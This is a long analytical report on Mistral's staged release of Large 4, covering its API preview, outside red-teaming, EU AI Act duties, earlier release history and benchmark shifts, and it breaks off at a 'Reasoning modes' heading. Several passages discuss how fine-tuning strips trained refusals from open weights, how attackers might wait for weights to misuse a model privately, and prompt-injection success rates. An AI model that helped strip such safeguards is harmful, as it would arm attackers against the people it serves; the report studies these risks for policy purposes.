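The argument for a trial before an irreversible release has four parts. Real users do things with a model that its developer never thought to test, so a few weeks of use will reveal faults. The developer can train those faults out while the weights are still on its servers. Defenders who get the model early can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have it. And if the trial reveals a serious enough problem, the developer can cancel the release.

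A trial can be worth holding even if only some of this works. But the option to cancel the release matters most when a model poses dangers that more training can't fix, and one that is good at reproducing vulnerabilities may well pose some.

### What real use can reveal

A public API is good at finding rare faults because so many people use it. If a fault appears with probability p in each request, the chance of it appearing at least once in n requests is

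1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in every 100,000 requests. Twenty testers sending 500 requests each would together have about a 10% chance of triggering it. Public users would have a 95% chance of triggering it within 300,000 requests, which a popular API can receive quickly. Someone would still have to notice the harmful answer, which is much harder when it looks like ordinary engineering.

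During Mistral's preview, the public sent a large volume of requests, but full moderation hid some of what the model would have done without it. Vetted partners and state authorities worked with less moderation, so they could see more of the model's own behaviour, but there were presumably far fewer of them.

Attackers also had a reason to wait, because Mistral had announced that it would release the weights by the end of the month. Someone with a good method for getting the model to produce attacks could use it in October, on servers that Mistral might be monitoring, or wait three weeks and use it in private. The misuse that Mistral noticed therefore probably came from the less careful attackers, and seeing little misuse during the preview would have been weak evidence that the model was safe.

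Much of what Mistral and the press have reported about the trial's results concerns the product. Stanciuc reports that Mistral made the existing reasoning mode 50% more efficient, besides adding the new ones. The main safety finding reported is that the model could help with attacks.

### Training the faults out

Mistral was still training the model during the preview, so the company could act on what it learned. The refusal rate on harmful cyber requests rose slightly. But Mistral planned to tighten its safeguards against misuse in the months after it released the weights, too late to affect copies that people had already downloaded.

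Fixing the problems found in a trial produces a model that the testers haven't tested. Reinforcement learning can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. A model that gets better at long coding tasks, as Large 4 did during the preview, may also get better at carrying out the steps of an attack. Test results from the preview model are therefore only partial evidence about the released one.

Software companies usually freeze a product before release and repeat the tests on the frozen version. For a model, that would mean keeping every harmful request that succeeded during the trial, running them against the final checkpoint, and giving the testers a few days with it. Mistral measured the refusal rate again on the released model, but it has not said whether the vetted testers got to repeat their work. A long freeze seems unlikely, because Mistral said the gains from training were still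 accelerating when it published.

### The defenders' head start

Three weeks is a short time to fix software. A security team that finds a flaw in an open-source library has to confirm it, report it to the maintainers and wait for a patch, and then every company that uses the library has to install the patch. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Some of Mistral's partners could have patched their own code within three weeks, but software that many companies share would mostly still have been vulnerable on 29 October.

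The head start also went only to a small group of vetted partners. A hospital or town council outside that group had only the moderated API until the weights came out, and it got the weights at the same time as attackers did.

The value of a head start for defenders depends on what attackers already have. If Large 4 had been far better at finding flaws than any other open model, three weeks of early access would have been valuable but probably too short. Attackers could already download Chinese models with similar scores, so defenders had less need for early access and less to gain from it.

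### Did Mistral leave itself room to stop?

Announcing a release date in advance makes it harder for a company to stop the release. Once Mistral had publicly promised the weights for October, it would have had to explain any delay to customers and journalists asking what had gone wrong. Every week of delay would also have made Large 4 look less impressive, because an American rival had planned to publish its weights in the same month and a stronger Chinese model was due in early November.

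The release date also left Mistral less of the trial in which to act on reports, because it first had to choose a final checkpoint, measure it, compress a second version and prepare the files. If that took a week, a problem reported after the middle of October would have reached the company after it had made most of the decisions. The two days between the date given to the press and the actual release show that the schedule had a little slack, but only within the public deadline.

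A stopping criterion, meaning a test result that obliges the company to hold the weights back, would have helped more than a later release date. It could be a specific capability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, or a level of performance after someone has removed the safeguards. The criterion should be written down before testing starts because people who want to release a model tend to find reasons to discount a bad result.

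Mistral does not appear to have published a criterion for changing its release plan. Its announcement says who would test the model and when the weights would come out, but the passage on red-teaming doesn't mention any finding that would have changed the plan. The company may have an internal criterion. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Mistral and fifteen other companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. If Mistral applied such a threshold to Large 4, outsiders don't know what it was or how close the model came to it.

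Mistral saw signs that the model could help attackers and published it anyway. That may have been reasonable, since any model that is good at security work will attract some misuse. But the misuse Mistral saw was not enough to stop the release, and the company hasn't explained what would have been.

### What happens to safeguards after publication

The main objection to Mistral's trial is that it tested the model behind the API's safeguards, whereas other people can retrain the model once the weights are public. Nobody can test the effects of that retraining through an ordinary API. Vetted testers had reduced moderation, which was closer to the conditions after release, but the model they used presumably still had its trained refusals.

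Researchers broadly share Maier's worry about fine-tuning and agree that the trained refusals of today's open models are fairly easy to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists this among the problems specific to open weights.

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining, but the early results were discouraging. Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues re-examined two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper. They found that small changes to the test conditions could make a seemingly durable safeguard fail, so a safeguard that withstands its developers' own tests may still fail against other attacks.

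In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had more success by removing text about biological threats from the training data before training began, so that the models never learned the material. The 6.9-billion-parameter models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, and the filtering didn't noticeably harm their other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the request.

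Leaving knowledge out of a model suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can omit a fairly narrow body of knowledge about pathogens and still have a useful assistant. But reproducing and patching a vulnerability takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting it, and Mistral wants the model to have that knowledge.

In 2026, Hossain and colleagues published *TamperBench*, a shared set of tests for resistance to tampering, and applied it to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences. The benchmark makes it easier for developers to report how well their safeguards hold up after retraining. Publishing such a result for Large 4 would have directly addressed Maier's objection, whether or not the safeguards held up.

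Mistral was well placed to test this itself. It had the weights, chips and staff, and it says it trained Large 4 in the same environment that it sells to customers as Mistral Forge, a service for customising models. It could have retrained a copy to be as harmful as possible, kept that copy on its own servers, and measured what it could do. This would have provided evidence about the worst case that three more weeks of API traffic would not.

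### How much risk did Large 4 add?

Defenders of open weights reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, not by the danger of the model in isolation. Marginal risk is the extra harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed this standard in 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. If an attacker can download an equally good model today, withholding Large 4 protects hardly anyone.

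Mistral's own charts support this reply. They give the following scores for open models on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, and Stanciuc reproduces those for CyberGym-E2E:

| Model | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 76% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% | 79% |
| Mistral Large 4, released model | 51% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% | 74% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% | 29% |
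| Beam 1.0 | 34% | – |

On these figures, an attacker who already had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or MiMo-V2.6-Pro would have gained little from Large 4. Open models are also widely used. *海外开源模型重新提速* (Chu, 2026), a Chinese report on Western open models, cites figures from Vercel, an American software company whose gateway routes requests to many models. Open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026, up from less than 10% in December 2025.

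The comparison is limited because the scores measure the models as published, with refusals that attackers can remove. GLM-5.3 scores 29% on CyberGym-E2E while its smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, scores 74%, possibly because the larger model refuses more of the tasks. If so, its score is little evidence of what a retrained copy could do. A proper estimate of marginal risk would compare retrained versions of all these models.

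The baseline for judging marginal risk also changes as developers release new models. Mistral's charts label the DeepSeek model "1017", which looks like a version date of 17 October, in the middle of the preview. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, but that model then becomes part of the baseline for the next developer. If ten successive releases each made attackers 5% more effective, the total increase would be about 63%. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge one release, but it isn't enough to judge whether the total increase from a series of releases is too large.

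Reflection, an American startup that builds open models, makes the stronger claim that openness can improve safety. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, told interviewers that closed laboratories have only a few hundred safety researchers, who can't find every problem in a complex model, while hundreds of thousands of people could examine an open one. He compared this with open-source software, where having many readers is supposed to make every bug easy to find. The comparison is only partly right. When someone finds a bug in open-source software, the maintainers publish a patch that most users have good reason to install. But people who want to misuse a model will keep the old version, even if the developer releases a fixed one.

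Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection's technology chief, adds that defenders are safer with many capable models from many suppliers, because a few dominant companies would be a single point of failure. The Hugging Face breach is a good example, because the defenders needed a second supplier when the first one's models refused.

Laskin and Antonoglou both accept that openness has limits. Antonoglou says developers should deploy models more carefully beyond a certain level of capability, and Laskin wants industry and governments to jointly set the terms for releasing models above some risk threshold. Chu adds that Anthropic, which is warier of open weights, also wants open and closed models to meet the same safety thresholds. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where the threshold is and who decides that a model has crossed it. Mensch has publicly disputed warnings about superintelligence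 escaping control, and prefers monitoring AI agents and improving security engineering to a deliberate slowdown.

### How other developers staged their releases

OpenAI ran the best-known early staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. In February it published a version with 124 million parameters but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, because it worried about uses such as fake news and spam. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November. Between these steps it looked for misuse and gave a few research institutions early access to the larger versions. By November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

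Unlike Mistral's API preview, each stage of the GPT-2 release gave outsiders weights they could retrain, so OpenAI could observe what people did with an altered model before it published a stronger one. OpenAI also gave itself almost nine months and set no public date for the full model. But it only partly controlled the timing. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, released their own replication of the full-sized model, so for the last few months OpenAI was withholding something that people could largely get elsewhere.

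OpenAI released its open-weight language models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, after postponing them twice that summer. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the second delay on 11 July, when the launch was planned for the following week, and gave no new date. He said the company needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the weights back after release. A developer can evidently recover from missing an announced date, though OpenAI, which earned its money from closed models, probably had less to lose from a delay than Mistral would have.

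OpenAI also tested what other people might do to gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as it could make it at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It was slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but not a substantial advance on them. OpenAI had outside experts review the method and used the results in its decision to release the model.

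This test addresses both the main objection and the reply to it, because it measures the model after someone has removed the safeguards and compares it with what is already available. The result is still an estimate by OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. It also depends on how hard the team tried, and attackers have had more than a year since then to find better methods. But the result could have stopped the release, and API traffic is unlikely to provide evidence that could do the same.

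Like Mistral, Reflection announced a month for publishing its model's weights before it had finished testing the model. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on the company's first model, Beam, on 5 October, the day before Mistral's announcement. According to Chu, Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, and was then in final red-teaming, with its weights planned for October. Mistral included Beam 1.0 in its charts on 29 October, so testers could use the model by then, but its weights may not have been public.

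| Model | Before the full weights | Full weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Nine months in which OpenAI published smaller versions and shared larger ones with researchers | 5 November 2019 |
| gpt-oss | Two postponements, and tests of a deliberately harmful version inside OpenAI | 5 August 2025 |
| Beam | Red-teaming that was still under way at the announcement | Planned for October 2026 |
| Large 4 | 23 days of moderated public access, with looser limits for vetted testers | 29 October 2026 |

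The Chinese company Moonshot had probably released the weights of Kimi K3 by 28 July 2026, about three months before Large 4's came out, so attackers who wanted a large open model didn't have to wait for Mistral. The German site that carries Cornelißen's article published a piece on K3's weights, licence and costs that day. Cornelißen wrote on 30 October that Moonshot intended to release Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model by 4 November, and that it led Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, with 67%, against 41% for Large 4.

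If Mistral had waited another week, a much stronger open model might already have been available, and Large 4 would then have added less risk. But on 29 October, K3.1 Pro's weights had been promised and not yet released, so Mistral couldn't fairly count them as something attackers already had. The example also shows that a developer can always justify publishing by pointing to a competitor that is about to publish a more dangerous model.

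### What EU law required before the release

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. A year later, two months before Mistral opened the preview, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.

Every provider has to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts open-source models from the documentation duties, but under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if some users need a separate commercial licence. Antipov reports that Mistral requires companies that sell hosted access to Large 4 to get one, so the exemption probably doesn't apply.

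Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, have much heavier duties. They must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The open-source exemption does not cover these models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

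#### Estimating the training compute

The number of operations is roughly

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training actually achieves. Mistral gives 3,800 chips and Franzen about two months, here taken as 60 days, or 5.2 million seconds. A Blackwell chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. For utilisation, 35% is a reasonable assumption, since the figures that DeepSeek published for its V3 model, also a mixture of experts, work out at about that level. This gives

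3,800 × 5.2 million × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

This is 70% above the threshold. If Mistral did most of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast on these chips, the total would be 3.4 × 10^25 at the same utilisation. In 16-bit arithmetic, utilisation would have to be about 20% for the total to fall to the threshold.

Two checks give conflicting results. Pierre Stock told Nolan that Mistral trained the model on a 10-megawatt cluster. That is about 2.6 kilowatts per chip, which is plausible once cooling and networking are included, so the chip count looks right.

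The other check uses the amount of training text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 34 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. Reflection used 23.8 trillion tokens in Beam's main training run, according to Chu. Training Large 4 on the same amount would have taken about 7 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold.

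Reinforcement learning can add a lot to that. Reflection used 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam, or about 7.1 million chip-hours, more than the 5.5 million that Mistral seems to have used for the two months of training. Mistral also continued reinforcement learning after 6 October. Large 4 is therefore probably over the threshold, but this is far from certain. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities.

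#### When the duties began

The duties begin when a provider first places a model on the EU market, which the Act defines as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. Its recitals list APIs and direct downloads as ways of doing so. Mistral let anyone sign up for the preview and charged for it by the token, so the duties almost certainly applied from 6 October rather than 29 October. The Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, but a paid public service would be hard to describe that way.

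Some duties start even earlier. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. If Large 4 crossed the threshold, it probably did so during training, well before the preview.

The recitals also say that models should be evaluated, including by adversarial testing, in particular before they first reach the market. If Large 4 counts as a systemic risk, the red-teaming that Mistral announced for the weeks after 6 October could add to this pre-market testing but couldn't replace it. Mistral had measured the preview model's refusals and cyber skills, and may have done much more in private.

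Mistral has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks, including cyber offence, to define in advance what level of risk they'll accept, and to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. They also agree to build safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and to take into account how they'll distribute the model. For a developer that plans to publish its weights, this comes close to a commitment to run the test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. If Mistral applied the code to Large 4, the AI Office may have the stopping criterion and the results that the public lacks.

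Mistral didn't need the Commission's permission to open the API or to publish the weights. The Commission can ask for information, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. During the preview, Mistral could have obeyed any such order by switching off the API, but after 29 October it could no longer fully obey an order to recall the model.

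## How had Mistral released its models before?

Before October 2026, Mistral either published a model's weights by launch or did not publish them at all. Large 4 is the only main release that Mistral put on its API before publishing its weights.

| Model | First public access | How people got it | Gap between API and weights | Licence for the weights | Safety testing announced beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
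| Mistral 7B | 27 September 2023 | Download | Weights about 75 days earlier | Apache 2.0 | None known |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 December 2023 | Download | Weights 3 days earlier | Apache 2.0 | None known |
| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | API | No public weights | Private agreements only | None known |
| Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | API and download | Same day | Mistral Research License | None known |
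| Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | API | No public weights | Private agreements only | None known |
| Large 3 | 2 December 2025 | API and download | Same day | Apache 2.0 | None known |
| Small 4 | 16 March 2026 | API and download | Same day | Apache 2.0 | None known |
| Medium 3.5 | 28 April 2026 | API and download | Same day | Modified MIT | None known |
| Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | API | API 23 days earlier | Mistral's own | Red-teaming by outside testers before the weights came out |

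"None known" means Mistral does not appear to have announced any safety tests before the release. It may well have run some in private.

### Downloads before an API

Mistral (2023) released its first model, Mistral 7B, when the company was five months old. The model had 7.3 billion parameters, less than 1% of Large 4's total. Mistral released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep its legal notices. Mistral didn't open an API until December 2023.

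Mistral first released the model by tweeting a magnet link without explanation. A magnet link lets file-sharing software find a file on the computers of people who already have it, so there is no central copy to delete.

The reaction was partly hostile. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* drew on the outlet's own tests and on 178 questions and answers compiled by Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher. The model would explain how to kill someone and discuss the supposed benefits of ethnic cleansing. It refused some requests, but inconsistently, and might decline one question about hurting a person but answer a very similar one. Röttger mainly complained that Mistral had not mentioned safety at all, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had run no safety tests or had not published the results.

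Mistral's post about the model includes a notice that the chat version "does not have any moderation mechanism". 404 Media found from an archived copy of the page that Mistral added the notice after launch, when Röttger had already published the model's answers. Mistral also wrote in the notice that it looked forward to working with the community on guardrails, so outsiders were going to help make the model safer after its release. With Large 4, Mistral arranged for at least some outsiders to test the model before it published the weights.

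Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, its first mixture of experts, in much the same way. According to Willison's *Mixtral of experts*, it shared an 87-gigabyte file on 8 December 2023 through a link with no context. Mistral published its write-up three days later and began offering the model on its new API, which was in beta and required people to register for early access.

This time Mistral reported some testing. Its *Mixtral of experts* (2023) gives results from BBQ and BOLD, two tests of social bias, and says the model showed less bias than Meta's Llama 2 on BBQ. It also warns developers that unless they write instructions forbidding certain outputs, the model will "just follow whatever instructions are given". When it was published, people who had downloaded the file on 8 December had been using it for three days without the results or the warning.

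Mistral continued to release some models this way in 2024. It posted download links for Mixtral 8x22B in April and for Pixtral 12B, which accepts images, in September. It added each model to its API about a week after posting the links.

Mistral left moderation of its early models almost entirely to whoever ran them, and said that one of them would follow any instruction. It still argues that users should set their own limits, but it now also advertises the refusals it has trained into Large 4.

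### Weights for paying customers

Mistral began withholding some models' weights within a few months of its first release. When it opened its API in December 2023, it also offered Mistral Medium, which was stronger than Mixtral but which users could not download. In February 2024 it launched a new flagship, Mistral Large, on its own platform and on Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

Some customers could host these models themselves, although people often describe the models as hosted only. Mistral's *Au Large* (2024) offers "self-deployment" to customers with sensitive work, who can run the model on their own machines and get access to its weights. Mistral made a similar offer for Medium 3 in May 2025. Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, calls that model closed but notes that customers could host it themselves on four or more GPUs. Mistral (2025) lists no public weights for it.

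Under this arrangement, Mistral chooses who gets a copy and can bind them by contract. A bank can keep its data in-house without Mistral having to give the model to the bank's competitors or to criminals. The arrangement also gives customers much of the continuity that Mistral now presents as an advantage of open weights. But customers have to negotiate for a copy, and outside researchers can't examine the model.

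### The leak of January 2024

Private copies of a model can leak. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. It scored unusually well for a model that anyone could download. In some tests it even beat Mistral Medium, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

Many people took the files for an early version of Mistral Medium. Mensch confirmed that they came from Mistral, but in the statement VentureBeat quotes he called the model only "an old model". He said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy. Mistral had built the model quickly from Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers, and had finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B. Mensch apparently did not ask Hugging Face to remove the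 files, and left a comment there suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

The leak seems to have done Mistral little harm, because the model was already out of date and it advertised the company's work. A similar leak during Large 4's preview would have mattered more, because it would have given everyone the weights before the red-teaming was over. Mistral hasn't said whether any vetted partner held a copy of Large 4's weights during those three weeks or all of them worked through its servers.

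### Public weights with commercial limits

Mistral published the weights of Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, at its launch in July 2024, but charged for commercial use. Willison's *Mistral Large 2* explains that the licence allowed people to use and modify the weights for research and other non-commercial purposes, while businesses could use the model through Mistral's paid API. A business that wanted to run the weights itself needed a separate commercial licence, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-2-large-instruct*.

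The licence was a way to earn money from open weights, and it gave Mistral little more control over dangerous uses than Apache 2.0 would have.

Mistral (2025) returned to the Apache 2.0 license for its next flagship, Large 3, and released it on its own platform and on Hugging Face on the same day. Services run by Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and others offered it too. The announcement includes benchmark results, hardware advice and a plan for a further version, but describes no safety testing before the release. Mistral (2026) announced Small 4, a model with 119 billion parameters, in much the same way three months later.

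Mistral (2026) then released Medium 3.5, a model with 128 billion parameters, with open weights, although it had never publicly released the weights of Medium 3. The licence was a modified version of MIT, another short and permissive open-source licence. The Decoder reports that the modification made exceptions for companies with high revenue, and calls this a break from the Apache licence of Large 3 and Small 4. Mistral had already used a modified MIT licence for Devstral 2, a coding model, in December 2025, so the break was smaller than The Decoder's description suggests.

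Mistral has both tightened and loosened access to its best models over time. It offered them as unrestricted downloads in 2023, but kept the weights private in early 2024. It then released weights for non-commercial use, returned to unrestricted downloads in 2025, and now has a licence of its own for Large 4.

### What was new in October 2026

Large 4 was probably the first model that Mistral served to the public while promising to publish the weights later. Mistral's changelog, which covers January 2024 to October 2026, lists no other model with weights still to come. Small 3.2 had the opposite order, with its weights released on 20 June 2025 and the model added to the API three days later. However, the changelog rarely gives separate dates for weights, so other models could have been on the API a few days before their weights were released. It also doesn't cover the models of 2023.

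People had used unreleased Mistral models on other people's servers before. When Mistral launched Large 3 on 2 December, it announced that the model had entered the LMArena leaderboard in second place among open models that don't reason at length before answering. LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A model needs many votes to get a ranking, so visitors must have been using Large 3 before its launch, probably without knowing what it was. Microsoft's customers had also tried Mistral Large in a beta before its launch. Large 4 differed in that anyone could knowingly choose the model, pay for it and build on it, and the release date for the weights was public.

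Mistral had previously used the "Public Preview" label for Medium 3.5, whose weights people could already download, as InfoQ's *Mistral Adds Remote Agents and Work Mode to Le Chat* (2026) reported.

Two other parts of the October plan have no known precedent at Mistral: the announcement that outside organisations would red-team the model before the weights came out, and the looser moderation for those testers. Mistral had given favoured customers early access before, but there is no sign that it had given them a less restricted version of a model that the public was using at the same time.

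Mistral also used to give each improved version a new number. Small 3, 3.1 and 3.2 appeared within five months of each other in 2025, and people could download and compare all three. In October 2026, Mistral published only the further-trained weights and kept the name Large 4. Nobody outside the company can download the 6 October version to repeat the tests that Mistral reported that day.

### Why Mistral may have changed its practice

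Mistral has described what it did during the three weeks but has never clearly explained why it didn't publish the weights on 6 October.

Mistral came closest to giving a reason for holding back the weights when it mentioned unfinished training to Franzen. But unfinished training had not stopped it from publishing weights before. When it released Large 3, it wrote that a reasoning version was "coming soon" and published the two versions that were ready. (Its changelog has no later entry for that reasoning version.) Mistral could also have published the preview weights in October and followed them with a Large 4.1.

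Mistral hasn't said why it held back the preview's weights, but it had a good reason. People tend to judge an open model by the first version they download, and waiting clearly improved that first impression. The extra training lifted Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 just past the 40% that Mistral gives for the Chinese model GLM-5.3, so Mistral could say that Large 4 led all open models on the test. If Mistral had released the preview's weights too, hosting companies would have had to install a very large file twice, and groups such as Unsloth would have had to convert it twice.

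Two reasons, both inferred, may help explain why Mistral announced the model before it was ready. One is competition, because Reflection had presented Beam the day before. The other is that Mistral was replacing older products. It set 31 October as the deprecation date for both Large 3 and Medium 3.5, and customers moving to Large 4 needed some time to test it. The API preview let them start on 6 October, while waiting for the final weights would have left them two days before that date.

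Mistral announced red-teaming for the interval before the weights' release, but didn't say it was holding them back because they might be dangerous. Still, the model's cyber capability seems to have influenced the plan. Mistral's announcements of Large 3 and Small 4 don't discuss cybersecurity, while Large 4 was the first flagship it sold largely on that skill, and it chose testers who could judge it. But because Mistral fixed the release date in advance and named no result that would change it, it probably fitted the testing into the interval rather than delaying the release mainly for testing.

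Revenue from hosting is a natural suspicion, and Mistral has not given it as a reason. When Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, it had to compete from the first day with other companies that were selling the same model. For Large 4's first 23 days, anyone who wanted the model had to use a service that Mistral controlled. It also set a higher price. Large 3 launched at $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, and Large 4's list price is nearly three times as much. (It is lower than the $1.50 and $7.50 that Mistral charged for Medium 3.5.)

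Even so, three weeks of exclusive sales can't have been worth much, particularly as Mistral halved the price for the first two. The licence protects its income for far longer, because companies that want to sell access to Large 4 need a separate agreement with Mistral. Judging by its earlier releases, Mistral restricts the licence or keeps the weights private when it wants to earn more from a model. The preview may have had the welcome effect of winning customers early, since a company that has built a product on Mistral's API has some reason to stay.

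Mistral's public commitments alone explain even less. It made promises about dangerous capabilities in Seoul in May 2024, then published the weights of Large 2 on launch day two months later. It signed the EU's code of practice in 2025 and then released Large 3 in the same way. In 2023 it had said it would "progressively and methodically release new models", but this referred to closing the gap with closed competitors through a series of open models, not to releasing a single model in stages.

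The commitments could have begun to matter once Mistral had a more capable model. Large 4 was also its first flagship since the European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. But a company mainly trying to comply would have finished its red-teaming before opening a paid API on 6 October, and could then have released the API and the weights together, as Mistral did with Large 3.

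## What did the public receive on 29 October, and on what terms?

The files Mistral published on 29 October contain a further-trained version of the preview model. In *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*, Dotson (2026) quotes Pierre Stock as saying that the open-weight version "continues reinforcement learning training" from the preview. The two versions have the same size and design but different weights.

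Mistral used the same name for the API preview and the released model. Its documentation listed the preview as "mistral-large-4" on 6 October, and CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026), a developer guide from the day after the weights came out, gives that name for the released model. A company whose software requested "mistral-large-4" in early October and again in November probably got answers from two different models without changing its code.

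### Three more weeks of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits programming and patching because a computer can run each of the model's attempts against tests, so nobody has to write out a correct solution.

Mistral says it used feedback from the preview in this period, but it doesn't describe the training tasks or what it rewarded. The released model uses fewer tokens to reach its answers, so Mistral may have rewarded short reasoning as well as correct results, though a model can also use fewer tokens because it makes fewer false starts.

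Mistral credits the extra training with "massive improvements" in coding and defensive cybersecurity. The published scores support this only in part:

| Test | Preview model | Released model | Same test conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 28.3% | 41% | Uncertain |
| Coding Agent Index | 49.8% | 48% | Probably not |
| CyberGym-E2E | 82% | 79% | Unknown |
| Resistance to attacks such as injected instructions | 93.3% | 97.1% | Apparently |
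| Refusal of harmful cyber requests | about 95% | 96.6% | Apparently |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | No score | 19.7% | – |

The Coding Agent Index, which Artificial Analysis compiles, looks like a small loss, but the arithmetic suggests that the test changed. In its October announcement, Mistral gave the preview's scores on the three parts of the index: 61.7% on DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering), 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA (understanding a body of code) and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a command-line terminal). The index was their plain average:

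(61.7 + 59.4 + 28.3) / 3 = 49.8

If Artificial Analysis calculated the released model's 48% in the same way, its three scores must add up to about 144. Terminal-Bench accounts for 41 of that, so the other two scores average about 51.5%, compared with 60.6% for the preview. Either three weeks of training aimed at coding lowered the model's average on these two coding tests by about nine points, or something about the testing was different.

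The drop from 49.8% to 48% is poor evidence that the model got worse, because a difference in the test is the more likely explanation. According to Mistral's footnote to the preview scores, Artificial Analysis ran these tests privately, before the public launch of the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and scores the result. Artificial Analysis may have altered the harness before launch, moved to newer versions of the tests or changed how it combines them. The released model also uses shorter reasoning, which could lower its score somewhat on hard problems.

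The same doubt applies to the Terminal-Bench gain, which Mistral and most of the press presented as the main improvement. In its 29 October chart, Mistral labels the preview's 28% as self-reported, presumably because Artificial Analysis never published that run. The model probably did improve, since 13 points is a large gain and it used 30% fewer output tokens, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The true gain is more than 13 points if the public harness is harder than the private one, and less if it gives models better tools. Mistral could settle this by running both checkpoints through the current harness. The released model beats GLM-5.3 by one point on this test, which Dotson reasonably calls a tie.

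The score on CyberGym-E2E, which tests reproducing and patching real vulnerabilities, fell from 82% to 79%. Mistral's claim of a massive improvement in defensive cybersecurity is hard to reconcile with this, though the drop may mean very little. If the test had 300 tasks, the difference would be nine tasks, and a model's results vary by a few tasks between runs. More refusals could also explain the drop. A model as skilled as the preview that refused 3.7% of the tasks would score 0.82 × 0.963, or 79%. Mistral says the released model does this work without unnecessary refusals, but gives no refusal rate for legitimate tasks.

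The clearest safety improvement is in resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an AI agent will follow them. 日本時事新聞's *仏ミストラル、最大AI「Mistral Large 4」の重みを公開 1兆パラメーター、商用利用も可* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Mistral's test results, in which the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 6.7% to 2.9%. This matters for companies that let the model act on their systems, but it does nothing to stop an owner who wants to misuse the model.

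Mistral published no FrontierCode 2.0 score for the preview, so the test cannot show any change since then. Cognition, a coding company, keeps the test private and grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's code change. Large 4 leads the open models in Mistral's chart with 19.7%, just ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 19.3%. Cornelißen gives 46% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the gap between open and closed models on this test is far larger than the gaps among the open ones.

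The two comparisons Mistral ran with Surge AI don't measure the change from the preview to the released model either. Surge's annotators rated the preview out of five, but for the released model Mistral reports how often graders preferred its answer to a rival's.

### Reasoning modes

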